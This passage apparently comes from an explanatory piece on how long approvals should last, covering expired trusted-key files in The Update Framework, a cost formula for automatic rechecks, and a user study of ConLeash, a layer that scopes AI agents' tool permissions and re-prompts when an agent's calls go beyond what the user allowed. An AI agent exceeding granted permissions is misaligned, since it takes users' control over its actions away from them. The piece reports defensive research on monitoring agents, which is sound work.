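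Renewal can also fail for technical reasons. An early specification of The Update Framework, hosted by Nmap, requires an update to end with an error if the file of trusted keys has expired. That is the safe choice, but a publisher who forgets to renew the file also stops users from receiving security fixes.

The lifetime formula can include such failures. Suppose that one automatic recheck in 1,000 fails for no good reason and that each failure interrupts work worth $50. The average cost of a recheck then rises from 0.1 cents to 5.1 cents. With the other numbers unchanged, the best lifetime rises from 2.4 hours to about 17 hours. The reliability of automatic checks may therefore matter far more than the cost of running them.

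Shortening the lifetime of each approval could leave a system with wider permissions than it had before, because users tired of prompts may grant broader approvals, as some users of coding assistants have. In a study by Li, Khabra and colleagues, 13 of 16 participants said they had chosen "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

Li, Khabra and colleagues tried to make the narrow choice as convenient as the broad one. Their program, ConLeash, runs between the agent and its tools and lets users grant lasting permissions with limits. A user whose agent wants to search for prices can allow all future searches within the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as a ban on sending strangers files from outside the project.

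On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 95.5%. In the user study, participants chose its limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the ordinary interface, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because the study had so few participants and the researchers were testing their own program. The study also didn't test whether people would still choose the sales folder after months of prompts, when they could stop the prompts by allowing the whole disk.
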